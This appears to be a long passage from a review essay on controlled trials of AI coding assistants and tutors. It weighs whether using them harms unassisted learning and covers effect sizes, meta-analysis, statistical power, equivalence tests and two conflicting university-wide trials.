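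Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested comprehension without relying only on memory. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short Java method by hand and another with an LLM, and only read the description of a third. The experimenters then planted errors in all three methods and asked the participants to find them with the code in front of them. The participants did not know about this task in advance.

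On average, people found 88.5 per cent of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80 per cent in code they had written with the LLM, and 66.9 per cent in code they had never seen. After adjusting for other factors, they also took about nine seconds longer per error in the LLM-assisted code than in their own (p = .043). People understood code they had written with the LLM somewhat less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than code they had never seen.

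Memory accounts for much of the advantage of writing by hand. Participants said that they had caught 59 per cent of the errors they found in their own code by remembering how it should look, against 34 per cent in the LLM-assisted code. Multiplying these shares by the success rates suggests that they spotted roughly half of all the errors in their own code from memory, and a little over a quarter in the assisted code. They made up most of the difference by reasoning about the assisted code. A quiz that hides the code prevents such reasoning, so it probably makes the loss look larger than it would be at work, where the code is on the screen.

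Balepur and colleagues found a similar split between remembering a program and being able to use it. They had 54 computing students build a small web game, either with an agent that edited the code directly or with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent scored more than 0.8 SD lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features with only the restricted chatbot, the students who had used the agent did about as well as the others, or slightly better. They had started from more complete programs, which helped, so the result does not show that their weaker understanding was harmless. The study had no group without AI because the researchers doubted they could enforce one.

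This objection applies less to Shen and Tamkin's quiz than to the Sydney one. Their quiz asked about Trio in general rather than the participants' own programs, so participants could not pass by remembering what they had typed, or fail merely because the assistant had typed it. But as sicpers.info points out, nobody has shown that people who do well on such a quiz would do better on a related task a week later. Anthropic also treats this as an open question in its post. The Codex trial with children retested learners after a week and detected no loss.

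Students' sense of ownership is less closely related to learning than recall or comprehension is. Bergh and colleagues asked students what percentage of the submitted code was theirs, how far they agreed with statements such as "This is MY code", and whom they would credit as its author. The ChatGPT group claimed less ownership on all three measures, and 38 per cent named ChatGPT as the main author or an equal partner. These answers may be accurate. If half the students pasted in a solution and the other half wrote their own, accurate answers would average about 50 per cent, and the group's average was 45 per cent. A lower sense of ownership would be worrying if it made students careless about their work, but the experiment did not test that.

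Another study, *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), reports on 33 students whose AI agents had written both the plan and the code for a course project. Of these students, 42 per cent credited themselves with at most a tenth of the code, yet 52 per cent felt responsible for its defects, which suggests that students can feel responsible for code without feeling that they own it. Of the 17 who felt responsible, six could not have changed the code without the agent.

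### Why these experiments found harm

In Cologne and in the Codex trial, learners who finished an exercise quickly could go on to another, whereas the developers and the Sydney students had a short, fixed list of tasks and stopped when they finished it. Shen and Tamkin cut their list from five tasks in early pilots to two, partly so that the AI group would not meet more concepts just by working faster. Their trial is therefore close to one in which everyone covers the same topics, the design that would isolate understanding in the Cologne experiments. Harm should be easier to detect in their trial than in one where learners can benefit from an assistant's main advantage, speed.

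Goedecke argues from a developer's side that someone who learns only 75 per cent as much from each task may still learn more overall by doing more tasks. Learning the same amount would take a third more tasks. The AI group's quiz average was about three quarters of the control group's, but the group saved only two minutes in 25, enough for less than a tenth more work. At that speed, extra tasks would not have made up the loss. Faster tools might change that, though Goedecke suspects that nothing replaces working through code by hand.

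Time is a better explanation of the Sydney result. The ChatGPT group spent a third less time on the functions, and about half as long on the hardest one. They may have remembered less because they did less thinking per minute, or because they saw the material for fewer minutes. Bergh and colleagues chose not to adjust for time because ChatGPT itself changed how long students took, the same problem that makes the Cologne estimates of understanding unreliable. Their estimate of the total effect is sound, but it cannot separate the two explanations. A trial in which everyone had to keep working for the same 24 minutes could.

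**Incentives.** The developers received a flat $150 and instructions to hurry. According to Anthropic's post, they knew a quiz was coming, but nobody earned more for doing well on it. One participant with AI wrote that they had become "lazy" and skimmed the introduction to Trio, and another regretted not taking time to read the assistant's explanations. The Sydney students' voucher did not depend on their scores either. In Cologne, where no loss appeared, students earned a bonus for correct post-test answers.

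Some experiments outside programming support this explanation. In three experiments by Oertel and colleagues, each with 172 people, participants who stored information outside their heads did better on the immediate task but worse on a surprise memory test. The loss almost disappeared when people who had to rely on the external store knew that the test was coming. The developers knew about their quiz and still did worse, so a warning is evidently not enough when the instructions also reward speed. Paying half the participants for their quiz scores would test the idea directly. However, flat pay and a deadline resemble the conditions of a job much more closely than those of a student revising for an exam.

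An assistant might harm some abilities more than others, and the Cologne post-test measured code writing, while the Trio and Sydney quizzes tested error-finding and recall. But the Munich trial also measured how well students understood code and found no significant difference, even though its exercise, like the Trio tasks, involved running several jobs at once. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found no significant difference in how well people understood code they had been given with or without AI help (p = .98), but most scores were close to the maximum, so the test may have been too easy to reveal one.

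The results also conflict less than they appear to. The Munich interval for ChatGPT's effect on knowledge included losses of up to about 0.3 SD, while the intervals for the developers and the Sydney students both started at a loss of about 0.2 SD. A true loss of about a quarter of an SD would therefore fall just inside all three intervals. It would be a coincidence for three trials to miss the true value in this way, and they tested different people on different things, but the results can be explained without supposing that ChatGPT did great damage in Sydney and none in Munich.

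Goedecke finds it odd that Anthropic's researchers used GPT-4o, an old model by the time the paper appeared, and wonders whether people would have had fewer problems with a better one. A stronger model might well have saved more time, but it seems less likely to have protected learning, because GPT-4o could already write complete answers to both tasks. The much weaker models in the Codex and Cologne experiments could also write complete answers to their exercises, and those experiments found no detectable loss in learning.

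Users now have less to do than the developers did. The developers had to read a chat window and then copy, type or adapt the code, and some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. An agent edits the files itself. Shen and Tamkin expect this to reduce learning further, because composing a question makes people think about the task. Balepur and colleagues' study came closest to testing that prediction. Its students sent the agent about six requests each while building the whole game. Those who pasted the assignment's wording into their requests understood their code least, and those who described the change they wanted in technical terms understood it best. Like the developers, the students chose how to ask, so the way they asked may not have caused the difference.

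## What the trials show side by side

The programming trials described so far contain ten comparisons in which researchers gave some learners an assistant, gave others none, and later tested everyone without it. The table lists them, with effects in SDs where the published figures allow it. A positive number means the learners with access did better. Brackets show 95% intervals, several of them calculated roughly from published averages and group sizes.

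| Trial | Learners | Language | Assistant | Length | Sample | Assisted effect | Unassisted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Children aged 10 to 17 | Python | Codex | 3 weeks | 69 | 1.67 | −0.05 (−0.53 to 0.43) next day; 0.28 (−0.20 to 0.76) a week later |
| Nie and colleagues | Adults in an online course | Python | GPT-4 chat | 9 days | 5,831, of whom about 2,670 took the exam | Not measured | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) |
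| Kosar and colleagues | First-year students | C++ | ChatGPT | 10 weeks | 182 | About 0 | About 0 (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Lehmann and colleagues, no pasting | University students | Python | GPT-3.5 chat | 45 minutes | 107 | 0.28 | 0.09 (−0.22 to 0.40) |
| Lehmann and colleagues, pasting | University students | Python | GPT-3.5 chat | 45 minutes | 69 | 0.76 | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.57) |
| Munich trial, hint-giving tutor | Introductory students | Java | Iris | 90 minutes | 187 | 0.76 | −0.07 (−0.36 to 0.22) |
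| Munich trial, ChatGPT | Introductory students | Java | ChatGPT | 90 minutes | 184 | 1.10 | −0.01 (−0.30 to 0.28) |
| Shen and Tamkin | Developers new to Trio | Python | GPT-4o chat | 35 minutes | 52 | 2 minutes faster (p = .39) | −0.74 (−1.3 to −0.2) |
| Bergh and colleagues | First-year students | C | ChatGPT | 30 minutes | 55 | 1.24 | −0.71 (−1.3 to −0.2) same day; −0.77 after 48 hours |
| Sankaranarayanan, unrestricted AI | Students and bootcamp graduates | JavaScript | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90 minutes | 52 | 27 points more checks passed | 46 points fewer repaired the bug (22 to 70) |

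Most groups did far better while they had the assistant. Without it, seven of the ten comparisons were close to zero and three were strongly negative.

An assistant's effect on people's performance while they use it is a poor predictor of its effect on how they do without it. The children with Codex had the largest advantage during practice but did about as well as the control group the next day. The assistant barely helped the developers learning Trio while they worked, and they then did much worse than the control group on the quiz.

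The assisted effects may be larger than people would see in ordinary work. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues also pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity. The average gain was 0.73 SD in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither of the last two differed reliably from zero. Most of the trials in the table used short, self-contained tasks like those in laboratory experiments.

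### Pooling the results

For their analysis of learning, Maier and colleagues used ten studies with 1,069 learners, which gave them 11 effects. A meta-analysis combines such effects into a weighted average. Theirs is a random-effects model, which assumes that each study has its own true effect, because the learners, tools and tests differ. Each study's weight is

weight = 1 / (v + τ²)

where v is the square of the study's standard error and τ² (tau squared) measures how much the true effects vary from study to study. Here τ² is 0.25, which is large compared with v in all but the smallest studies. The children's trial with Codex has a v of about 0.06, so its weight is about 3.2. A trial with ten times as many children would have a weight of 3.9, only a fifth more. When true effects differ this much, one large trial says little about the others, and the average improves mainly by adding more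 trials.

The pooled effect is 0.14 SD, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47. This interval covers only the uncertainty about the average, although Maier and colleagues describe such intervals in their methods section as the expected range of true effects. The true effects vary much more widely, with an SD of 0.5 (the square root of τ²), so the true effect in a new course could plausibly lie anywhere from a loss of about 1 SD to a gain of about 1.3. Roughly 86 per cent of the variation among the 11 results (I²) reflects real differences between studies, and the rest is chance.

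Whether students could use AI during the exam accounts for nearly half of that variation. In three of the ten studies, students with AI could also use it in the exam, and the average effect was 0.76 SD (0.24 to 1.28). In the other seven, nobody could, and the average was −0.06 SD (−0.36 to 0.24). The pooled figure of 0.14 therefore mixes assisted performance with learning, and −0.06 is the relevant estimate for what people can do alone.

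Even the results from unassisted exams vary more than chance would explain, and the SD of the true effects is nearly 0.4. Programming language, length of study, type of assistant and level of education explained none of this variation. Some of it may come from the place or the students. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) reports two randomised studies of AI-written traces that follow a program as it runs. It found better immediate performance at TU Delft, mostly on a lesson about while-loops, and no significant difference overall at the University of Toronto. The same true effect can produce a significant result in one place and a null result in another, so these results are weaker evidence of a real difference between the two places than they seem.

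It is unclear how many of the ten studies were randomised. Maier and colleagues write that four were experiments and six were quasi-experiments, in which researchers compare groups they did not form at random. But in their list of studies, they graded six with the tool for randomised trials and four with the tool for quasi-experiments, so they may have swapped the numbers. Two of those six allowed AI in the exam, which leaves four randomised studies that tested students without AI.

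Only two of the trials in the table above, the one with children and the one in Maribor, are among the ten. The search closed on 5 December 2025, before the Munich, Trio and Sydney results came out. The Cologne experiments were public by then, and the search included preprints, but its terms required the word "developer" or "programmer". The revised Cologne abstract contains neither, which probably explains the omission. Nie and colleagues' trial is also missing, though it had more than five times as many learners as all ten studies together.

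The meta-analysis and the table therefore draw on largely separate evidence. Pooling seven comparisons from the table in the same way, using the test taken soonest after the lesson, gives a random-effects average of about −0.1 SD (−0.3 to 0.1), close to Maier and colleagues' −0.06. This average leaves out Code in Place, where few people used the chat; the hint-giving tutor, which shared a control group with the ChatGPT group; and the bug-repair trial, which has no comparable score.

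The average effect is negative only because of the Trio and Sydney trials, which had 107 participants in total. Without them, the average is about 0.04 (−0.1 to 0.2). Dropping them because they found harm would be circular, but a conclusion that assistants harm learning on average would depend heavily on them.

Other reviewers have reached similar conclusions. Bergh and colleagues cite a different meta-analysis of programming education, in which students with AI worked faster and scored higher on their tasks but did not learn significantly more. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) cites a systematic review of LLMs in computer science education that found mixed evidence of learning gains.

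### How analysts' choices move a result

Pooling trials means reducing each one to a single number, and there is usually more than one defensible way to do that. Contractor and Reyes compared their own results with those of 14 earlier studies, three of them on programming, and recorded the two Cologne effects as 0.25 and 0.42 SD. Those figures are about two to three times what the revised Cologne regressions imply. The table gives five ways of calculating the same two effects.

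| Calculation | No pasting (SD) | Pasting (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in post-test scores, as in Contractor and Reyes | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Difference in gains, divided by the SD of the pre-test | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Difference in gains, divided by the SD of the post-test | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Regression in the original paper | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Regression in the revised paper | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The estimate in the first row includes the lead that ChatGPT users happened to have on the pre-test. The next two rows remove that lead in the same way and differ only in the standard deviation (SD) they divide by. Beginners' pre-test scores were bunched near the bottom of the scale, with an SD of about 3.3 questions, whereas post-test scores had an SD of 4.5 to 4.8. Dividing the same gain by the smaller SD gives an effect size about 40 per cent larger.

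Contractor and Reyes used the method in the second row for the Munich trial. If they had also used it for Cologne, they would have recorded 0.18 and 0.24. The change would barely move their overall average, since Cologne is one of 14 studies, but it matters to a reader who looks up Cologne in their list and sees two respectable gains. The revised regressions are the better guide because they adjust for the head start and the other recorded differences between the groups.

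Analysts also choose which outcome to record. For the study of children using Codex, Contractor and Reyes recorded the result for writing code on the next-day test (−0.05) but the result for changing code a week later (0.41), the largest of that week's three results. The result for writing code that week was 0.28, so using the same outcome both times would have made the delayed gain a third smaller. Maier and colleagues limited this choice by taking one result per study. For learning outcomes, they used the final exam when a study had both a midterm and a final.

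### How to read the null results

Seven of the ten comparisons are null results, and most of the trials behind them were too small to detect an effect that would matter to a school. The chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size is its statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. For two equal groups and the usual 5 per cent threshold, the number of learners needed in each group is approximately

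2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

where d is the true effect in SDs. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. An effect of 0.5 SD needs 63 learners per group, and an effect of 0.2 SD needs about 390. An effect of 0.1 SD, Kraft's median for education trials, needs nearly 1,600.

A good pre-test reduces the number of learners a trial needs, because it explains some of the variation in final scores. If the pre-test and other recorded traits explain half of the variation, as they roughly did in Cologne, the trial needs half as many learners, or about 195 per group to detect an effect of 0.2 SD. The largest group had 56 students in Cologne and 96 in Munich.

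Counting how many trials found a significant effect is misleading when the trials have low power. Suppose an assistant lowers scores by 0.2 SD in every course, and ten teams each test it on two groups of 35. Each team has about a 13 per cent chance of a significant result, so on average only one or two would find one. A reader who counted the results would conclude that the assistant is harmless. A team that did find a significant loss would report one of at least 0.47 SD, more than twice the true loss.

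Showing that an effect is negligible therefore takes an equivalence test, not just a failure to find an effect. The test is the formal version of the 90% interval check that Halsey recommends. It uses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. Researchers test whether the data rule out a loss as large as the margin, and separately whether they rule out a gain that large, each at the 5 per cent level. If the data rule out both, the effect is negligible by that standard.

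The table applies the test to the seven null comparisons, with a margin of 0.2 SD. The intervals are approximate.

| Comparison | 90% interval (SD) | Rules out a loss of 0.2? | Rules out a gain of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children with Codex, next day | −0.45 to 0.35 | No | No |
| Code in Place, effect of the offer | −0.02 to 0.12 | Yes | Yes |
| Maribor | −0.27 to 0.27 | No | No |
| Cologne, no pasting | −0.17 to 0.35 | Yes | No |
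| Cologne, pasting | −0.11 to 0.51 | Yes | No |
| Munich, hint-giving tutor | −0.31 to 0.17 | No | Yes |
| Munich, ChatGPT | −0.25 to 0.23 | No | No |

Only Code in Place meets both criteria, but its result is the effect of offering a chat that most people ignored, and the offer probably changed which students took the exam.

The interval for the Munich ChatGPT result extends past the margin on both sides by a few hundredths of an SD. It would fit within a margin of 0.3 SD, but that is about the average gain from human tutoring programmes, and few teachers would call it negligible. Researchers should also choose the margin before they see the interval.

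Equivalence tests also need large samples. If the true effect is zero, a trial without a pre-test needs about 430 learners per group to have an 80 per cent chance of passing with a margin of 0.2 SD, and about 1,700 with a margin of 0.1 SD. The laboratory trials were all too small to show that an assistant makes no difference, even if that was true.

In the studies Maier and colleagues pooled, results with a higher risk of bias averaged a gain of 0.32 SD, while those with a lower risk averaged a loss of 0.04 SD. They found no significant difference between the two groups (p = .28) and concluded that their findings hold regardless of study quality. That conclusion is too strong, because with five or six results in each group, the test could hardly have detected a real gap of that size. If the gap is real, the weaker studies have been making assistants look better than they are.

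They checked the learning studies for publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals leave disappointing results unpublished, and found no sign of it. With 11 results, those checks too have little power to detect it.

### Learners with more and less prior knowledge

Two of the trials allow a comparison between stronger and weaker learners on an unassisted test. In both, only the stronger learners appeared to benefit from access to an assistant. They scored higher than similar learners without one, by 0.90 to 0.95 SD in the children's later test and by roughly 0.55 SD in the pooled Cologne data.

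Neither trial found that the assistant set weaker learners back. If the pattern is real, assistants widen the gap between learners by helping those who are already ahead. That would still worry teachers, but a school would have less reason to remove the assistant than if it harmed beginners, and would look for ways to help weaker students use it as well as stronger ones do.

The agreement between the two trials is weaker than it looks. One trial tested general programming ideas, and the other asked a few questions about Python. In Cologne, the average student solved only three or four of the 20 pre-test questions, so many students in the upper half were still beginners. The Cologne estimate of how much more the upper half gained is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 4.8 questions, and Lehmann and colleagues reported the opposite pattern in their original paper.

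The other trials add little:

- Nie and colleagues' exam was too easy for the stronger students to show a gain.
- The Sydney students were too alike, since 48 of the 55 had up to a year's experience of C.
- Among the developers learning Trio, only four of the 52 had been coding for three years or less.

Maier and colleagues found no significant difference between university students and schoolchildren (p = .81), but a university student in her first week of Python may know less about programming than a twelve-year-old who has used Scratch for a year.

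In workplaces, the pattern is usually reversed. Shen and Tamkin review studies of call-centre agents, consultants and writers, and in most of them the least experienced people gained most from AI. One exception was a trial with small business owners in Kenya, in which advice from GPT-4 improved the results of the more successful owners and worsened those of the less successful ones. Most of these studies measured people's work while they had the assistant. A finished answer helps most when the user could not have produced one, so a tool that supplies it can narrow the gap in assisted work while leaving the gap in unaided skill as wide as before, or wider.

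Bergh and colleagues cite research that suggests why stronger students might learn more from the same tool. Stronger students tended to question an assistant's suggestions and fit them into their own reasoning, while struggling students more often accepted them uncritically. As in Cologne, though, the students chose how to use the assistant.

Testing the pattern properly would take a much larger trial. The difference in effect between two halves of a sample has about twice the standard error of the overall effect, so detecting a 0.2 SD difference between stronger and weaker learners takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of that size. Without a pre-test to reduce the variation in scores, the trial would need nearly 1,600 learners with access to an assistant and as many without. The researchers would also need to decide in advance how to divide stronger from weaker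 learners, because changing the dividing line after seeing the scores can easily produce a false pattern.

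## Evidence from other subjects and university-wide trials

Most of the programming trials had too few learners to detect effects of the size education programmes usually have. Larger trials in other subjects have found clearer effects, some positive and some negative. GPT-4 lowered exam scores in Turkish mathematics classes, while similar models raised test scores among students who had a text to study. Of two university trials published in 2026, one found that an assistant lowered course grades, and the other found that AI tools raised exam scores by nearly as much.

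### Practising mathematics

The closest of these studies to a programming course is *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, published in 2025 by Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues. It followed nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students in mathematics, a subject that students, like beginners in programming, learn largely by solving exercises that an assistant could solve for them. The students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chat, with a GPT-4 tutor that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the solutions, or without AI. They then all took an exam without AI.

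Students with the ordinary chat scored 48 per cent higher than the control group on the practice problems, and students with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. On the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chat scored 0.19 SD lower than the control group, while those who had practised with the tutor scored about the same as the control group (−0.01 SD). Axios' *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms* (2024) opens with the claim that students who prepare for maths exams with generative AI do worse than those who don't, but this was true only of students who used the ordinary chat.

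The 0.19 SD loss in the Turkish trial is well inside the intervals from the Munich and Maribor programming trials, so it does not contradict their null results. ChatGPT could have caused a loss of the same size in those two trials that went undetected.

The trial is also the best evidence that a hint-giving tutor can prevent the loss. But besides refusing to give answers, the tutor used hints that teachers had prepared for the course. That preparation may have mattered as much as the refusal, since the Tsinghua learners whose chatbot was only instructed to teach did no better than those with an ordinary chatbot.

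### Studying a text

Assistants look better when the task is to understand a text. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment with 334 university students in Berlin. The students first read a few pages of an introductory economics textbook and took a 25-question test. They then had 25 minutes to study a second excerpt for another test. One group had only the text, a second also had a GPT-4-based tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading alone. Nobody could take notes, open other websites or use the tutor during the test, and each correct answer earned 25 cents.

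The researchers had preregistered the prediction that students would learn more if they had to read alone before using the tutor. Instead, students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than the control group (95% interval about 0.11 to 0.56), and students who had to wait for it scored 0.13 SD higher (−0.11 to 0.37).

The abstract says that unrestricted access "significantly outperforms" restricted access, but the gap of 0.21 SD has a p-value of .066, and its interval just includes zero. The experiment is good evidence that the tutor helped and that making students wait was no better than free access, but weaker evidence that waiting was worse. The chat logs may explain the difference, if it is real. Students who had the tutor throughout used it gradually more as they read, whereas those who had waited sent a burst of long messages as soon as they got access, which may have interrupted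 their reading.

Fischer and colleagues also found that the gains were concentrated among students who had done worse on the first test and those who said they were less prone to procrastinate. By contrast, the stronger learners gained most in the children's trial with Codex and in the pooled Cologne data. Both patterns could be right, because a tutor that explains a textbook can most help students who did not follow it, but all these findings come from splitting modest samples into subgroups.

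In Contractor and Reyes's experiment at Middlebury College, an American liberal arts college, students also had to hand in work, which makes it more like a programming course. The 211 undergraduates each had 35 minutes to learn about a topic and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Students with AI access could use any AI tool, and the researchers left a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o open on their screens, so they could have ChatGPT write the essay.

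On the unassisted test immediately afterwards, students with access scored 0.28 SD higher than those without, and a week later they were 0.21 SD ahead. In percentage points the lead fell by nearly half, from 7.2 to 3.9, but the fall looks smaller in SDs because scores varied less on the later test. The first test had only five questions, so a lead of 7.2 points is about a third of one question. With 211 students, the standard error is about 0.14 SD unless adjusting for the pre-test removes much of the variation, so the true gain could be close to zero or as high as half an SD.

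The essay results give some support to the test scores. Graders rated the first essays of students with access to ChatGPT 0.34 SD higher, which could reflect ChatGPT's writing. A week later, everyone wrote another essay on the same topic without AI, and the students who previously had access still scored 0.24 SD higher.

### What students did with ChatGPT

To explain these gains, Contractor and Reyes propose a model in which a student divides her effort between research (reading and searching) and writing. Both produce knowledge. Writing also produces the essay, whose quality depends on how well she writes and how much she knows. In the model, AI changes this in two ways:

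- As a tutor, it makes each unit of research effort produce more knowledge.
- As a writer, it breaks the link between the student's own work and the quality of the essay. She then has less reason to put effort into either activity, so she learns less.

The model allows for either a gain or a loss, depending on whether tutoring or delegation has the larger effect. Since scores rose, tutoring must have outweighed delegation on average. Students with access also spent a smaller share of their time writing, by about five percentage points, and a larger share reading and searching, by about four. This shift fits the model, but we can't tell from it which mechanism was responsible, because both predict less time spent writing.

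Comparing students by how they used ChatGPT gives a better check. From the chat logs, the researchers classed 61 per cent of AI users as working with the AI, mainly by asking it to explain concepts, 9 per cent as having it do the work, and 27 per cent as doing both. Students who had it do the work handed in better essays than the control group in the first session, but had no advantage in the unaided essays a week later. The other two groups scored higher than the control group on the tests in both sessions.

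The abstract presents this contrast as a main result, but it depends on very few people. If about half of the 211 students had access and 70 per cent of those used AI, there were about 74 users, and 9 per cent of them is about seven people. The users also chose how to use the AI, as the Cologne students did.

Even so, the model helps to explain why the Turkish students lost and the Berlin and Middlebury students gained. Mathematics students learn by solving problems and are then tested on solving more, so they lose practice in the tested skill whenever they hand a problem to the assistant. The Berlin students had no work to hand over. The Middlebury students could delegate the essay, but they were tested on its topic, which they could learn by reading instead of writing.

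In a programming course, a student new to loops needs an explanation, as the economics students did, and then practice, as the mathematics students did. If an assistant helped with explanation but hurt practice, its average effect would be near zero, which is roughly where the pooled programming estimates lie. The Cologne experiments are consistent with this but too imprecise to confirm it.

Pay may have helped too, as it may have in Cologne, since the Berlin and Middlebury students both earned more for doing well.

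### Maryland's course assistant

Hour-long experiments cannot show how having an assistant for a whole term affects students. The University of Maryland asked a group of its own education researchers to test its Virtual Study Assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025 they randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their course websites. The courses ranged from English and mathematics to biology and social science (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*).

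The assistant in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) was a chatbot built on GPT-4o that searched the course materials for passages relevant to a student's question. Instructors chose the materials and could switch the assistant from answering directly, the default, to guiding students towards an answer.

Among 2,379 students, those in classes with the assistant got lower final grades. The gap was 0.37 SD between sections of the same course, and 0.27 to 0.29 SD across all courses, depending on the version of the paper. Students with access also viewed fewer course pages, were active on fewer days and participated 0.90 SD less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

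The result is more uncertain than one would expect with 2,379 students, because the researchers randomised instructors. Chance may have put more of the strict graders or better teachers in one group. If average grades in comparable classes typically vary by 0.4 SD between instructors, the difference between two groups of 15 instructors has a standard error of about 0.15 SD, nearly four times what it would be if the researchers had randomised students individually.

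The revised version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports the all-courses estimate as significant only at the 10% level, which implies a 95% interval from a loss of about 0.6 SD to roughly zero. The larger estimate comes from the closer comparison but fewer instructors.

### Bartanen's objections

In October 2026 Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, argued that the paper's main claims were "at best, unsupported". His central point, in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), is that few students used the assistant. About 15 per cent of students with access tried it, and about 40 per cent of those used it only once. Use was concentrated in one or two science and technology courses, mostly near exams. If half of the 2,379 students had access, only about 110 used it more than once.

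If the assistant affected grades only through use, the loss per user would be 0.37 divided by 0.15, or about 2.5 SD. That would move a typical student to the bottom 1 per cent of the class. Bartanen concludes that if the losses are real, access must have affected students in some other way, and thinks a reader could reasonably dismiss the losses as implausible.

He also objects to the word "tutoring". Only two instructors finished the term with the assistant set to guide students. Students sought information, explanations or solutions in about three quarters of requests, and asked for feedback on their own work in only 0.7 per cent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply to the assistant as they introduced it and do not show whether a more structured AI tutor would help.

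The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the assistant but did not use it. The university takes this to mean that access alone is not a teaching method. It could also mean that the assistant had little to do with the difference. The 15 instructors with the assistant may have set fewer online quizzes and discussions than the other 15, which would lower recorded participation whatever their students did. Course grades often include marks for such work, so lower participation could reduce grades without reducing what students knew. Alternatively, the presence of an official chatbot may have encouraged students to use ChatGPT elsewhere, or instructors may have relied on it to answer questions they would otherwise have answered themselves. In the online Python course, too, the offer of a chat seemed to put off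 people who never opened it.

Bartanen's argument about the size of the effect is persuasive, because a loss of 0.37 SD from a chatbot that 85 per cent of students ignored is much more likely to be an overestimate than a true measure of harm. He has less reason to expect exactly zero, since offering a chatbot can change a course even if nobody uses it. The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, told *Inside Higher Ed* that "We don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*), and the wider release is still on hold.

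### Tools that instructors built at 19 universities

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, encouraged instructors to design whatever AI tools they thought would help their own students, whereas Maryland used a single assistant. They gave the instructors technical support and a platform for sharing ideas. The trial ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 and involved 7,200 students in 55 classes, most of them in applied subjects such as statistics, data analytics and forecasting. Bastani and Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish trial, are among the 52 authors.

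Some of the instructors built chatbots that coached students by asking questions, and others built tutors for exam practice. Many built assistants that helped students find course materials. In eight classes, students interviewed simulated characters, such as a company's stakeholders. The average class had tools for three different teaching purposes.

The researchers grouped classes by subject and level, then randomly chose which would introduce their tools at once and which would wait a term. They measured learning by exams that students took without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. Because they also had scores from earlier terms, they could compare how much each group had changed:

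effect = (AI classes now − AI classes before) − (control classes now − control classes before)

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It removes the effect of any lasting difference between instructors, such as strict marking, because a strict marker was also strict in earlier terms.

Exam scores rose by 0.32 SD when the researchers weighted students equally (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 SD when they weighted classes equally (0.02 to 0.51). Both estimates are large by Kraft's threshold of 0.20, but both intervals start close to zero. The researchers detected no change in engagement or course evaluations. In a survey, students who said the tools had improved their experience outnumbered those who said the tools had worsened it by 16 to 1, though only 41 per cent of those invited replied.

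The main weakness is that the researchers excluded some classes from the analysis. Under a preregistered rule, they dropped classes whose instructor, curriculum or assessments changed substantially during the study. For the exam results, they also dropped classes that allowed AI in exams. Instructors redesigning a course around AI may have been more likely to change its exams, so the two groups could have lost different kinds of classes. Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing exclusions that suit them, but it does not ensure that the remaining groups are comparable.

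Instructors also knew which group they were in. If they set their own exams, as most university teachers do, those who had built an exam-practice tool might have written exam questions similar to its practice questions. Students who had used the tool would then score higher without knowing much more about the subject. Both possibilities could have made the result larger, though neither is evidence that it is wrong.

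### Why the two trials disagree

| | Liu and colleagues (Maryland) | Li and colleagues (19 universities) |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 2,379 | 7,200 |
| Randomised | 30 instructors | 55 classes |
| What students got | One ready-made assistant | Tools designed by their own instructor |
| Outcome | Final course grades | Exams without AI |
| Compared with | Other instructors' classes | Other classes, after subtracting earlier scores |
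| Effect (SD) | −0.37 in the same course; −0.27 to −0.29 in all courses | 0.32 by student; 0.26 by class |

The intervals barely meet, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Li and colleagues attribute their success to letting instructors design the tools. This is plausible, because an instructor who builds a role-play exercise will probably devote class time to it, whereas students can easily ignore a link on a course website. Most instructors in Li and colleagues' study also required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer. Only two instructors at Maryland kept their assistant in a mode that worked even roughly like this.

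But the trial compared classes that had instructor-built tools with classes that had none. No class received a ready-made chatbot with the same technical support, so the explanation relies on a comparison between separate trials that differ in every row of the table. Some of the gain may have come from redesigning the course. Li and colleagues cite an average gain of 0.47 SD among science students from active learning, which requires no AI and has students discuss and solve problems instead of only listening. An instructor who spends weeks building practice materials may teach better whether or not a chatbot delivers them.

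The 19-university trial also has a better outcome measure and comparison than Maryland's. Supervised exams are much closer than course grades to the unassisted tests in the programming experiments, and the earlier scores protect against chance differences between instructors. The trial therefore deserves more weight on the narrower question of what students can do alone. It does not show how well the average AI tool works, because the instructors had chosen to design their own and had help from a research team.

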